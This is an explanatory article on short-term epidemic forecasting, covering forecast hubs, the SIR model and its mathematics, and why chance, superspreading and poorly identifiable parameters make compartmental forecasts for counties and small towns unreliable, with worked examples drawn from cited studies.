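# Why compartmental epidemic models struggle at sub-national scale, and how machine-learning forecasters have compared

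## What does a local epidemic forecast predict, and what kinds of model produce one?

An epidemic forecast predicts a number that a health authority will publish later, such as how many people hospitals will admit with influenza in a given week or how many COVID-19 deaths a state will report. Forecasters usually look one to four weeks ahead. They give a range as well as a best estimate, because a small change in people's behaviour or in the virus can turn a slow rise into a steep one. Most forecasting models are one of two kinds. Compartmental models, which epidemiologists have used for about a century, divide a population into disease states and calculate how many people move between them. Statistical and machine-learning models find patterns in past data and extend them, often without representing how the disease spreads.

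### What a forecast covers

FluSight, the influenza forecasting programme of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a current example. In CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) of 30 November, the national forecast for the week ending 12 December was 10,900 to 41,400 hospital admissions for influenza, and 2% to 9.2% of emergency department visits. The top of the admissions range is almost four times the bottom, probably in part because the data were delayed. The surveillance data stopped at 21 November, three weeks before the end of the forecast week, although the report was dated only twelve days before it.

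Forecasters of respiratory disease mostly predict four weekly quantities: reported cases, hospital admissions, deaths, and the share of emergency visits that a disease accounts for. These lag infection by different amounts. A case report usually arrives earlier than a death report, which is why Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, regard case forecasts as potentially more useful for action. But case counts depend much more than admissions on how many people get tested. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026) calculates the emergency measure by dividing the week's visits with a discharge diagnosis of influenza by all emergency visits that week. A share suits a system in which hospitals report voluntarily, because a hospital that stops reporting is removed from both the numerator and the denominator.

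Forecast areas range from a whole country to a single county. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many teams, took case forecasts for the nation, the states and all 3,143 counties. FluSight covers the nation and the states. Below the state level, the Flu MetroCast Hub collects influenza forecasts for cities and their surroundings. A team at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst runs the hub and sets its rules in epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub 2025-2026 Guidelines*. Most of its areas are health service areas (HSAs), each a county or a cluster of counties that shares hospital care. North Carolina instead uses seven regions of adjacent counties, and New York City counts as one area.

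MetroCast teams submit forecasts on Wednesdays, when complete data are available only through the previous Saturday. Horizon 0 is therefore the current, unfinished week, and the furthest horizon is three weeks later. For each week, a team supplies a set of quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound a 95% prediction interval.

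### Forecasts and scenario projections

Modellers use a forecast to state what they expect to happen, and a scenario projection to work out what would happen under certain assumptions, usually over several months. MADMC's *Comparative Guide to Seasonal Influenza Modeling Tools* (2026), from a disease-modelling centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of projecting hospitalisations and deaths in a mild and a severe season if vaccine uptake among older adults fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. The guide also distinguishes the nowcast, an estimate of the present week from reports that are still incomplete.

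CDC's COVID-19 projections for 2025–26 depend on assumptions about new variants. CDC's *Scenario Modeling Methods* describes one scenario in which no variant emerges that can substantially evade existing immunity, and another in which a variant with a moderate ability to evade it arrives around 1 November. The modellers did not claim that either scenario would happen.

Projections can differ greatly between scenarios. In *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak*, Keeling and Dyson (2024) re-examine projections that their group at the University of Warwick made in December 2021 for England's first Omicron wave of COVID-19. If Omicron was half as severe as the earlier Delta variant, the projected peak was about 13,600 hospital admissions a day under the weakest controls and about 1,850 under the strictest. Some of the group's scenarios matched the actual peak, while others greatly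 overshot it. Keeling and Dyson conclude that choosing among plausible curves was harder than producing one, and that for this wave the choice largely depended on guessing correctly how people would behave.

Researchers can score a forecast against what happened because it doesn't depend on a scenario's assumptions. If admissions differ from a scenario projection, that alone doesn't show the projection was wrong, since the assumption may have failed rather than the model.

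### The SIR model

The simplest compartmental model has three compartments. S is the share of the population that is susceptible, I the share that is infectious, and R the share that has recovered and is immune. Leaving out births and deaths, Keeling and Dyson write the flows as:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that share changes per day. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infectious person would infect each day if everybody else were susceptible. The recovery rate, γ, determines the average infectious period, which is 1/γ days. The product SI is based on the assumption of even mixing, in which an infectious person meets others at random and a share S of them can still catch the disease. The three rates of change add up to zero because everyone who leaves one compartment enters the next.

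The basic reproduction number, R0, follows directly. In a fully susceptible population one case infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, so

R0 = β × (1/γ) = β/γ.

To get the speed of early growth, take I out of the second equation as a common factor, which gives dI/dt = (βS − γ)I. At the start of an outbreak of a new disease almost everyone is susceptible and S is close to 1. Then dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I, and the solution is exponential growth:

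I(t) ≈ I(0) × e^((β − γ)t).

The early growth rate is therefore β − γ, which equals γ(R0 − 1), so the outbreak grows only if R0 is above 1. If part of the population is immune at the start, the rate is βS0 − γ, where S0 is the initial susceptible share.

Suppose β is 0.4 per day and γ is 0.2 per day. People are then infectious for five days on average, R0 is 2, and infections at first grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Growth slows because each infection removes a susceptible person. The infectious share peaks when new infections equal recoveries, which happens when βS = γ, or S = 1/R0. In this example, half the population is still susceptible at the peak, about 15% are infectious and 35% have recovered. After the peak, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so the epidemic shrinks. Some people are still infected during the decline,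 but about a fifth of the population never catches the disease.

The time-varying reproduction number, Rt, is the average number of people one case infects at time t. In this model it equals R0 × S(t). It is above 1 while the epidemic grows, 1 at the peak and below 1 during the decline. With a fixed β, Rt crosses 1 only once. In a real epidemic, β also varies with people's behaviour, the season and the dominant variant, so Rt can cross 1 many times.

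Many models, called SEIR models, add an exposed compartment, E, between S and I for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

Modellers forecast with such a model by adjusting its parameters until its output fits the data up to a given day, then running the equations forward (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020, *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*). The equations give infections, but a hospital needs to know admissions. Keeling and Dyson convert one to the other by multiplying new infections, βSI, by the proportion that need medical care, and allowing for a delay. In CDC's scenario model, the proportion varies with age and immunity, and the delay is one week.

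### Other kinds of model

Compartmental models are one type of mechanistic model, a class of models that represent transmission explicitly. A metapopulation model gives each of several places its own S, I and R compartments and links the places by travel. An agent-based model simulates individual people and their contacts, which requires much more data and computing.

A statistical model needs none of this. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, has one that extends the last four weeks of data in a straight line. Another simple Delphi model does not use the current trend and takes its quantiles from values recorded around the same point in the season. An autoregression is slightly more elaborate. It predicts next week's value as a weighted sum of the values in recent weeks.

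Machine-learning models also extrapolate from data, but they are more flexible and learn their forecasting rule from many examples. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) used gradient-boosted trees to predict the influenza share of emergency visits in 173 large metropolitan HSAs. Each tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits on the input data. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

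These two families overlap, and the difference between them matters less than the difference between both and the mechanistic models. Adiga and colleagues point out that statistical methods are fast but depend on past data for training, and that because they leave out the causes of spread, they have difficulty when people change their behaviour in response to an epidemic. For the same reason, a purely statistical model is poorly suited to scenarios such as a 30% fall in vaccination, unless its data contain something similar. A mechanistic model can take the change as an input. That advantage may not carry over to a forecast two weeks ahead, since behaviour may not change much in that time, and if it does, the modeller still has to guess how.

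Hybrid models combine the two approaches. In one design, a neural network estimates how β changes from week to week, and compartmental equations use that estimate to calculate infections. Other hybrids are looser mixtures. For example, the company Predictive Science fits a model to each US state's influenza admissions, but uses a simple statistical forecast instead for states with few admissions.

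An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models, whatever their type. If three models forecast medians of 40, 50 and 90 admissions for next week, an ensemble that takes the median of the three gives 50. The result would be the same if the outlying value were 60 instead of 90. Repeating this at every quantile produces a full range.

### Forecast hubs and the baseline

Forecasts from different teams are hard to compare if each team picks its own dates, places and measures, so a forecast hub sets common rules. Its organisers fix the targets, deadline and file format, collect every team's forecast before the outcome is known, and keep the dated files public. They then combine the forecasts into an ensemble, and score the ensemble and the individual forecasts once the data arrive. MetroCast, for instance, closes submissions at 8 p.m. Eastern Time each Wednesday, checks every file automatically,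 and commits in advance to an end-of-season evaluation plan.

CDC has run influenza forecasting challenges every year since the 2013–14 season, except 2020–21, when little influenza circulated. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that 34 teams contributed forecasts of hospital admissions from 53 models in the latest complete season. CDC classified the models it evaluated as statistical, mechanistic, artificial intelligence or machine learning, or ensemble. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and of cases that July. A sister project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, started in December 2020 to produce longer-term projections.

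Hubs also produce a deliberately naive forecast, called the baseline, which repeats the last observed value and bases its uncertainty on the size of past changes. If a county reported 120 cases last week, the baseline's median is 120 for each of the next four weeks. Lopez and colleagues used this kind of baseline for COVID-19 cases, and FluSight's baseline repeats the previous week's admissions. Forecast scores are usually given relative to the baseline's score.

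The baseline, which repeats last week's figure, is easy to beat during a steep rise because a flat line falls further behind every week, but it can be hard to beat in a quiet month. A model that does worse than the baseline over a whole season has been less useful than last week's figure would have been.

### Who uses local forecasts

MADMC lists the main purposes of short-term forecasts in public health and health care as awareness of the current situation, planning, public messaging and operational decisions. The obvious local uses are planning hospital staffing and beds. In South Carolina, the project behind *Machine learning approaches for real-time ZIP code and county-level estimation* gave health systems local estimates of COVID-19 hospitalisations. The health systems were using these to decide where to send mobile screening clinics, and the next planned use was to inform staffing and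 bed capacity. The estimates were nowcasts rather than forecasts, but a forecast would support the same decisions with more notice.

Policymakers often want to know how an intervention would change an epidemic, which is a question for scenario projections rather than forecasts. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, which surveyed 143 people from 46 countries, found that the projected impact of interventions was the most commonly communicated result (65%), just ahead of the epidemic peak (64%). The Scenario Modeling Hub's projections guided the extension of COVID-19 vaccination to school-age children in the US in 2021 and the booster recommendations of autumn 2022.

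Local health departments make limited use of models. For *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 staff from three state and six local departments in Montana, Utah and Washington. Their main tools were dashboards of simple incidence rates. One state official described counties where the whole health department is about half of one nurse's job. Several participants distrusted models after inaccurate or inconsistent predictions during COVID-19, and some wanted scenarios to include only measures their jurisdiction could legally take.

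This is a small sample from three western states, and everyone in it had some experience with models, so the average department may well use them less than the interviews suggest. But the interviews point to a problem specific to small places. If modellers pool data from several jurisdictions to get enough cases, the result no longer applies to any one of them, but if they use only one county's low counts, local staff do not trust the predictions.

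## Why does an SIR model become less reliable as the population shrinks?

The SIR equations give the average course of an epidemic in a very large population. They treat infection as a continuous flow between compartments, so they can give a single figure of 11.4 new infections for next week, with no range of other possible outcomes. Actual infections happen one at a time and partly by chance. Someone who catches influenza and stays in bed may infect nobody, while the same person at a wedding could infect a dozen guests. These chance differences mostly cancel out over thousands of cases but not over ten, so a small outbreak can stray far from the average even if the modeller has every parameter right.

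### Chance in small outbreaks

Modellers study the effect of population size with a stochastic version of SIR, in which infectious people meet others at random times and every run gives a different epidemic. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (Britton, 2018) plots runs for populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 beside the SIR curve. In each run, R0 is 2 and 5% of people are infectious at the start. Runs with larger populations stay closer to the curve. The random variation in the total number of people infected, as a share of the population, is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so it is ten times as large in a population 100 times smaller.

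Outbreaks that begin with a single case vary widely in size. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, simulated 10,000 of them in a community of 1,000 people with an R0 of 1.5. The SIR equations give a single prediction for this community, that 58% of people catch the disease. In the simulations, about two-thirds of the outbreaks died out after a few infections. The sizes of the others centred on 583 people, with a standard deviation of just over 50, or nearly a tenth of the mean. In a city of a million, the standard deviation of these larger outbreaks would be about 0.3% of the mean. But about two-thirds of all outbreaks would still die out early, because in this model the chance of that happening after a single case is 1/R0, whatever the population.

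For this reason, the SIR equations can overestimate the average outcome even in a very large population. *The deterministic Kermack-McKendrick model bounds the general stochastic epidemic* (2016) shows that the overestimate is appreciable when an outbreak starts from a few cases and R0 is not far above 1. The model's reliability therefore depends more on the number of current cases than on the number of residents, and small places have more trouble mainly because they seldom have many cases at once. A county in the middle of a large wave may be easier to predict than a whole state in the first week of an outbreak.

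### Superspreading

These simulations give everybody the same rate of contact. Real cases vary much more, and a few people cause a large share of transmission. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) argued that an average such as R0 can hide this variation, and pointed to the SARS epidemic, in which certain individuals infected unusually many others.

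Modelers usually represent superspreading in two steps. They first draw each case's infectiousness from a gamma distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. They then draw the number of people that case infects from a Poisson distribution whose mean is that infectiousness. Together, these steps produce a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. A small k means that cases differ greatly in infectiousness. As k becomes very large, the R²/k term approaches zero and only the Poisson variation remains.

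If n cases infect others independently, their means and variances add up. The next generation of cases then has mean nR and variance n(R + R²/k). Dividing the variance by the square of the mean gives the squared coefficient of variation (CV), where the CV is the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean:

CV² = n(R + R²/k) / (nR)² = 1/(nR) + 1/(nk).

Both terms have n in the denominator, so the CV is proportional to 1/√n. The square-root rule therefore also applies to the number of cases.

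Suppose each case infects 1.1 people on average (R = 1.1), with a dispersion parameter k of 0.1. Ten cases then infect 11 people on average, but the standard deviation is slightly larger than the mean, with a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 1.04. With 1,000 cases, the CV is 0.10. One case infects nobody with probability (1 + R/k)^(−k), or about 78%, and there is about an 8% chance that all ten infect nobody. The 95% prediction interval for the next generation after the ten cases runs from 0 to 42, and that generation has a 58% chance of being smaller than ten even though R is above 1. A local health officer who sees cases fall from ten to six has therefore learned very little about whether the epidemic is growing.

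A k of 0.1 is near the low end of the estimates for COVID-19. In *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China*, Endo and colleagues (2020) inferred it from the sizes of early national outbreaks. Kirkegaard and Sneppen (2021), in *Superspreading quantified from bursty epidemic trajectories*, obtained a similar value, 0.11, from daily counts in Denmark's 98 municipalities. They used local data because the bursts in local case curves average out in a national total. But Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall (2023) reviewed 28 studies in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* and found estimates from 0.04 to 2.97, with a pooled value of 0.41. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* gives 0.32 and 0.41 for two outbreaks in New Zealand.

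The formula gives these results for an R of 1.1:

| Dispersion k | CV of next generation, 10 cases | CV of next generation, 1,000 cases | Chance that 10 cases infect nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superspreading | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.002% |
| 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 8% |

With the pooled estimate of k, the variation is a little over half as large as with a k of 0.1, and ten cases hardly ever die out in one generation. Even without superspreading, the number of new infections from ten cases has a CV of 0.30, which is large for a forecast one generation ahead. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (Penn, Pakkanen and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which outbreak sizes vary greatly even without superspreading.

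Penn and colleagues also find that this randomness grows quickly. In the example with ten cases and a k of 0.1, the CV rises from 1.04 after one generation to about 1.95 after four. If a generation of COVID-19 takes six days, four generations take 24 days, well within the usual range of a forecast. A forecaster who allows only for uncertainty in β and γ will therefore publish intervals that are much too narrow.

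In the formula, n is the number of infections, but a health department sees only reported cases. Suppose ten reported cases represent 100 infections, and the department also detects a tenth of the next generation. A formula in Kirkegaard and Sneppen then gives a CV of about 0.44 for the next reported count, rather than the 1.04 obtained by using the ten reported cases as n. Local counts can therefore be somewhat more predictable than they look, if the share of infections reported stays constant.

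### Extinction, imported cases and single-site outbreaks

In the SIR equations, the infectious share can become tiny but never reaches zero. In a model of a small town, a hundredth of a case can persist through the summer and grow into an autumn wave if β rises or people lose immunity, even though the disease would have disappeared from the real town. *Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling* (2021) explains that in a population with births and deaths, if R0 is above 1, the infection never dies out in the deterministic model but always does eventually in the stochastic model. Extinction may take longer than any forecaster needs to consider in a large city, but it can happen after every outbreak in a small town.

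When cases are few, an epidemic can be likely to die out even if R is above 1. With R fixed at 1.1 and k at 0.1, the chance that all chains of transmission from the same ten cases end without a large epidemic is about 84%. Without superspreading, it is 14%. The deterministic equations predict certain growth in both situations.

Javan, Fox and Meyers (2023), in *Estimating the undetected emergence of COVID-19 in the US*, applied this reasoning to every US county. They ran a stochastic compartmental model with superspreading 100,000 times for each of several reproduction numbers, assuming that counties detected a tenth of their cases. They then calculated the probability that a sustained epidemic was under way when a county had reported a single case. This was 81% at a reproduction number of 2.8, the median for US counties in early 2020. At 1.1 it was only 13%, and even 21 reported cases raised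 it no higher than 57%. Their estimates for 16 March 2020 correlated with which counties reported more cases in the following week, so a model of this kind can be informative about a place with almost no data, although it estimates only the probability that an epidemic exists, not the course of the epidemic.

Each run began with one infected person, and no other infected people arrived later. Javan and colleagues note that repeated arrivals would lower the estimated risk, because several reported cases might then belong to separate small clusters.

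Imported cases also determine when the next outbreak starts after a local extinction. A modeller can add a small, constant inflow of infected visitors to the equations, but in a small place they arrive irregularly. *Plug-and-play inference for disease dynamics* (He, Ionides and King, 2009) fitted a stochastic compartmental model to weekly measles reports from 20 towns and cities in England and Wales, starting in 1950. The fitted average number of infectious visitors present at any time was 2.9 for London, which had more than three million people, and 0.01 for Halesworth, a town of 2,000. The average describes London well because an infectious visitor was almost always present, but Halesworth usually had none, and the date of the next arrival depended on chance.

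A single event or institution can also dominate a small area's figures. *Characterizing superspreading events and age-specific infectiousness* (Lau, Grenfell and colleagues, 2020) examines COVID-19 in five Georgia counties from March to early May 2020. Dougherty, a rural county, had 1,628 reported cases, a number comparable to that of Cobb County in metropolitan Atlanta, which had about eight times the population. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong superspreading and a high initial R0 may explain this, and they cite evidence of superspreading at a funeral. They estimated R0 at 5.2 in Dougherty, against a median of 3.3 across the five counties. The two explanations are hard to separate because a burst of infections at one event also raises the estimate of R0.

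A simple SIR model does not represent individual events, such as a funeral where many people are infected. If a modeller fits it to the weeks around one, the burst of cases can only appear as a higher transmission rate, β, and the forecast then applies that rate to the whole county for the following weeks. An outbreak in a prison or a nursing home causes the same error. It may account for most of a county's cases for a fortnight and then stop because few susceptible people remain inside, while hardly anyone outside has caught the disease.

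### Uniform mixing in a town and in a state

The SIR model's assumption of uniform mixing, that any two people are equally likely to meet, should work better in a small place. It is not true anywhere, since people meet their household, classmates and colleagues far more often than strangers, but it is a more reasonable approximation for a town with two schools and one supermarket than for a state whose residents mostly live hours apart.

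A state's published epidemic curve is the sum of local outbreaks that peak at different times. Suppose a state consists of two towns of equal size, and each has an epidemic with an R0 of 2, in which about 15% of residents are infectious at the peak. If the epidemics coincide, the state's peak is also about 15%. If the second epidemic begins only after the first has finished, the state has two peaks of about 7.5%, but a single SIR model fitted to the early growth would predict one peak of about 15%. With dozens of towns, the sum becomes a long, low wave that no single pair of β and γ can reproduce, though each town may follow its own SIR curve quite closely.

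The evidence that small places have this advantage is weaker than the argument for it. In their measles model, He and colleagues raised the number of infectious people to an exponent that equals 1 under uniform mixing. The estimates averaged 0.99 and showed no clear trend from Halesworth to London, so by this measure uniform mixing fitted the largest city as well as the smallest town. The fitted infectious period did change with size, from about two days in the smallest towns to 12.5 days in London. The real infectious period of measles does not differ that much between places, so the parameter was probably compensating for something missing from the equations, perhaps the time the infection took to spread between neighbourhoods. He and colleagues conclude that variation in transmission plays a role that depends on population size. If so, the uniform-mixing equations could match London's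 curve only with a biologically odd parameter value.

He and colleagues also found that the model needed random variation in the transmission rate, as well as chance events affecting individuals, to fit the data. Variation in the rate affects everyone in a place at once, as cold weather or a change in behaviour would, so it does not average out over many cases. The fitted amount was not clearly smaller in the big cities, and London's was among the largest. The square-root rule therefore overstates how precise a forecast for a large population can be. A state with 100 times as many cases as a county has a tenth of the relative variation from individual chance, but it may have just as much from causes shared by all its residents.

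### Predicting the size of an outbreak

How far does chance limit a forecaster who knows the parameters exactly? Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, answered this for outbreaks that health authorities keep under control, so that each case infects fewer than one other on average. In his model R is again β/γ, the contact rate divided by the removal rate, and removal includes isolation as well as recovery. For an outbreak that starts from one case, the mean final size is 1/(1 − R), and the squared coefficient of variation is

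CV² = R(1 + R)/(1 − R).

At an R of 0.9, the average outbreak has ten cases and the standard deviation is about 41, because most outbreaks are tiny and a few are many times larger than the average. Drake takes a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 1 as a rough upper limit for a reliable forecast. Staying below that limit requires an R of less than about 0.41, or a removal rate more than 2.41 times the contact rate, which few control programmes achieve.

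Drake also simulated outbreaks that grow, with an R0 of 2 or about 1.1, until an intervention cuts R to 0.5. The CV was above 1 in every example and increased with the delay before the intervention, so acting early makes an outbreak more predictable as well as smaller. No forecaster could do better than these figures, because they exclude error in the parameters and the model. Drake says the limit applies to statistical analysis and expert opinion as much as to epidemic models, and machine-learning forecasters cannot avoid it either. The deterministic SIR model has the particular weakness that its single curve does not show this limit.

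Measles records from small, isolated populations seem at first to contradict Drake. In *Predictability in a highly stochastic system*, Caudron, Mahmud and colleagues (2015) examined pre-vaccination records from the Danish island of Bornholm, the Faroe Islands and four Icelandic districts, including Reykjavík, with average populations of between 3,600 and about 47,000. Measles needs a population of roughly 250,000 to 500,000 to persist, so in all these places it repeatedly died out until travellers brought it back.

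Caudron and colleagues used a version of SIR that advances in steps of about two weeks. Before vaccination, almost everyone eventually caught measles, so over the decades the number of infections had to roughly equal the number of births. Comparing cumulative births with cumulative reported cases therefore showed what share of cases went unreported and how the number of susceptible people rose and fell. The researchers then simulated each epidemic 10,000 times, starting from the numbers of susceptible and infected people at its onset.

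The average predicted epidemic size accounted for from 49% of the variation in actual sizes in Akureyri (7,000 people) to 88% in Hafnarfjörður (6,000 people), so accuracy did not simply follow population. Caudron and colleagues suspect that mismatched boundaries between the birth and disease records hurt the Akureyri predictions. The model was worse at predicting how epidemics ended. In the three largest populations, some simulated epidemics lingered until the next one began, whereas measles had actually disappeared. The model also badly underestimated the largest epidemic in the Faroes.

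These percentages are probably higher than a forecaster working at the time could have achieved. Caudron and colleagues fitted the model to the whole record, including the epidemics whose sizes they then predicted. They also started each prediction only after cases had passed a threshold, which they chose to best match the data. The threshold excluded introductions that did not cause an epidemic, and whether an introduction will cause one is one of the hardest things to predict. They did not try to predict when measles would return, and say that this may be impossible.

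The two results are compatible because the outbreaks ended for different reasons. The outbreaks Drake studied ended while nearly everyone was still susceptible, so only chance and control determined their size. A measles epidemic on an island ended when it ran short of susceptible people, mostly children born since the previous epidemic, so the researchers could calculate a limit on its size in advance. The community's small size and isolation may have made the epidemic easier to predict, because the infection could spread through the whole community in a few months.

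Forecasters of influenza or COVID-19 in a county rarely have a count of susceptible residents. People can catch both diseases repeatedly, and many infections go unreported, so forecasters cannot calculate the number from births and past cases. They have to estimate it from the same small, erratic case counts as the model's other parameters.

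## Why is it hard to fit a compartmental model to one county's data?

In an SIR model, many pairs of values for β and γ usually fit a county's recent case counts about equally well. These pairs can produce nearly the same forecast for the next two weeks but different estimates of how large the epidemic will become, or what would stop it. The model then lacks practical identifiability, which means the limited, noisy data cannot narrow its parameters to a useful range. This can happen even when the model has structural identifiability, which requires only that perfect data would determine a single set of values.

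### Two epidemics with the same early growth

Suppose that cases in a county of 20,000 people grow at 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week. The early growth rate is β − γ, so β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 would fit. So would β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, with which an infectious person infects fewer people each day but stays infectious for twice as long. If nobody is immune at the start, the largest share infectious at any time is 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0, and the share who ever catch the disease, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z). The two epidemics turn out very differently:

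| | β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 | β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average infectious period | 5 days | 10 days |
| R0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Share infectious at the peak | 6% | 15% |
| Most new infections in a day, as a share of the population | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Share ever infected | 58% | 80% |

The curves separate only as people become immune. Growth at any time is βS − γ, so the two growth rates differ by 0.1 × (1 − S). Once 10% of the county has caught the disease, cases grow at 0.07 per day if R0 was 1.5 and at 0.08 if it was 2. If those rates held, a county that reported 200 cases one week would report about 326 the next at the lower rate and 350 at the higher. Random variation in a count that size is about 18 in either direction, so one more week of data would barely help the modeller choose between the two R0 values.

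An unknown reporting fraction widens the range of possible case totals. If the health department detects a quarter of infections, the county will eventually report about 2,900 cases with an R0 of 1.5, or 4,000 with an R0 of 2. If the fraction could be anything from 10% to 25%, the total could be anything from 1,200 to 4,000. A slowdown in growth doesn't determine R0 or the reporting fraction either. Suppose growth falls to 0.08 per day after 500 reported cases. If R0 is 1.5, 6.7% of residents have been infected and the department is detecting 37.5% of infections. If R0 is 2, 10% of residents have been infected and the department is detecting 25% of infections.

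*A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (Piazzola, Tamellini and Tempone, 2020) shows that under-reporting can prevent a modeller from determining the transmission rate β, even from data without noise. If the curve of infectious people is exact but scaled down by an unknown factor, the modeller can work out the recovery rate γ, but only the product of β and that factor. Knowing how many people were susceptible at the start would separate the two, but counties rarely have that figure.

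Counts of recovered people also solve the problem in theory, though not early in an epidemic. In one of Piazzola and colleagues' simulations, there were three times as many infections as the data showed. When the data stopped before the peak, a factor of two fitted slightly better than the correct factor of three, but its predictions were far from the true course. When the data reached or passed the peak, the best-fitting factor was three. When the researchers supplied the correct factor, they estimated β and γ reasonably well even from the early data, so the reporting fraction was the main obstacle in this example.

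### How much data the parameters need

Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They simulated an epidemic in a city of ten million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, to resemble New York City before its lockdown in March 2020. They added random noise to the daily counts up to about the peak, fitted the model, and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimates of β and γ lay very close to a line along which β − γ is constant, so the growth rate was nearly always right. But the estimates of R0, whose true value was 3, ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. On that line, those two values of R0 correspond to infectious periods of about 6 and 29 days.

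The researchers' mathematical explanation is that, until about 80% of the way to the peak, raising or lowering β and γ together changes the epidemic curve less than any other change of the same size. They calculated that, with 60 days of data and every infection detected, a statistical test would have only an even chance of detecting such a change if it lowered R0 from 3 to about 2.2. A modeller who wrongly kept the value of 3 would overestimate infections up to ten days after the peak by nearly 10% of the population.

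Both results depend on heavy noise. In the calculation for 60 days, the typical error in a daily count is nearly as large as the count itself. An error that size seems too large for a city of ten million, but not for a county that reports five cases one day and none the next.

Melikechi and colleagues also fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020. As they raised the assumed reporting fraction from 1% to 25%, the estimate of R0 rose from 1.03 to 3.58, while β − γ stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 per day. At 1%, the fitted infectious period was little more than an hour. They point out that such values are unrealistic and that outside information about γ would rule them out, so a modeller who uses medical studies of the infectious period can estimate R0 better than these figures suggest. The growth rate is also suspect, because at 0.6 per day cases double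 in just over a day, and part of that increase probably came from the city's rapid expansion of testing.

Some quantities can be estimated much earlier in an outbreak than others. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, simulated 30 days of observations of a fast outbreak. For eight quantities, they calculated how much more probable the true value becomes, on average, once a modeller has seen the data. They treated the initial susceptible share as unknown, as it usually is for influenza. After five days of data, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than it had been with none. The peak's height and timing were also fairly clear by the time it arrived. R0 and the final size were almost as hard to estimate as the individual parameters, and the transmission rate, β, was the hardest. The recovery rate,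 γ, became clearer during the decline, when infections fall at close to that rate.

Mild and slow outbreaks were the hardest to learn about, even though they provided more days of data before the peak. In a quarter of the combinations that Case and colleagues tested, the data up to the peak made the true susceptible share slightly less probable on average. They conclude that the model is better at forecasting the peak than at estimating the mechanisms behind it. It may forecast the peak less well in a real county, because β never changes in their simulations and the outbreak always peaks because of immunity. If an epidemic peaks because people start staying at home, the earlier case counts contain little information about when that will happen.

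Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose a common scale for comparing such results, the Practical Identifiability Index (PII). If a parameter's confidence interval runs from L to U, then

PII = log10(U/L).

A PII of 1 means that the upper end of the interval is ten times the lower end. Karami and colleagues call a parameter tightly constrained if its PII is below 0.1, weakly constrained from 0.1 to 1, and poorly constrained from 1 upwards. For example, an interval for γ from 0.1 to 0.2 has a PII of 0.30, so γ is weakly constrained.

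They tested the index on simulated epidemics, mostly in a population of 500,000. In the SIR model, β was easy to estimate on its own but took longer when γ was also unknown. An SEIR model with three unknown rates needed 30 to 70 observations, depending on the noise, before every PII fell below 1. Counts of infectious and recovered people helped a lot, but few counties have them.

The PII makes results easier to compare, but it measures only the width of an interval. By the end of the simulations, 104 of the 135 combinations of model, parameter and noise were tightly constrained, but in 27 of those the 95% confidence interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Whether a parameter is tightly constrained can also depend on the assumed noise. With San Francisco's daily influenza counts from 1918 and a noise model that allows extra scatter, the interval for γ still reached zero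 after all 63 days, which makes the PII infinite.

### Noisier data in a single county

The growth rate is the easiest quantity to estimate in these studies, but even it is uncertain in a small county. If a county reports 20 cases one week and 40 the next, the estimated growth rate is 0.1 per day, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.18 from counting variation alone. At those rates, the county could have anywhere from 54 to 470 cases a week two weeks later. For a state with 2,000 and then 4,000 cases, the same calculation gives about 14,400 to 17,800 cases a week. Superspreading would widen both ranges.

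Reporting also introduces errors. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes the COVID-19 data for the Austin area of Texas, which has almost 2.3 million people in five counties. On 1 February 2021 the city reported almost 6,000 old cases, some from several months earlier. Two weeks later a winter storm largely stopped reporting. A modeller who fitted β to the raw counts would have wrongly inferred an explosive rise in transmission and then a collapse.

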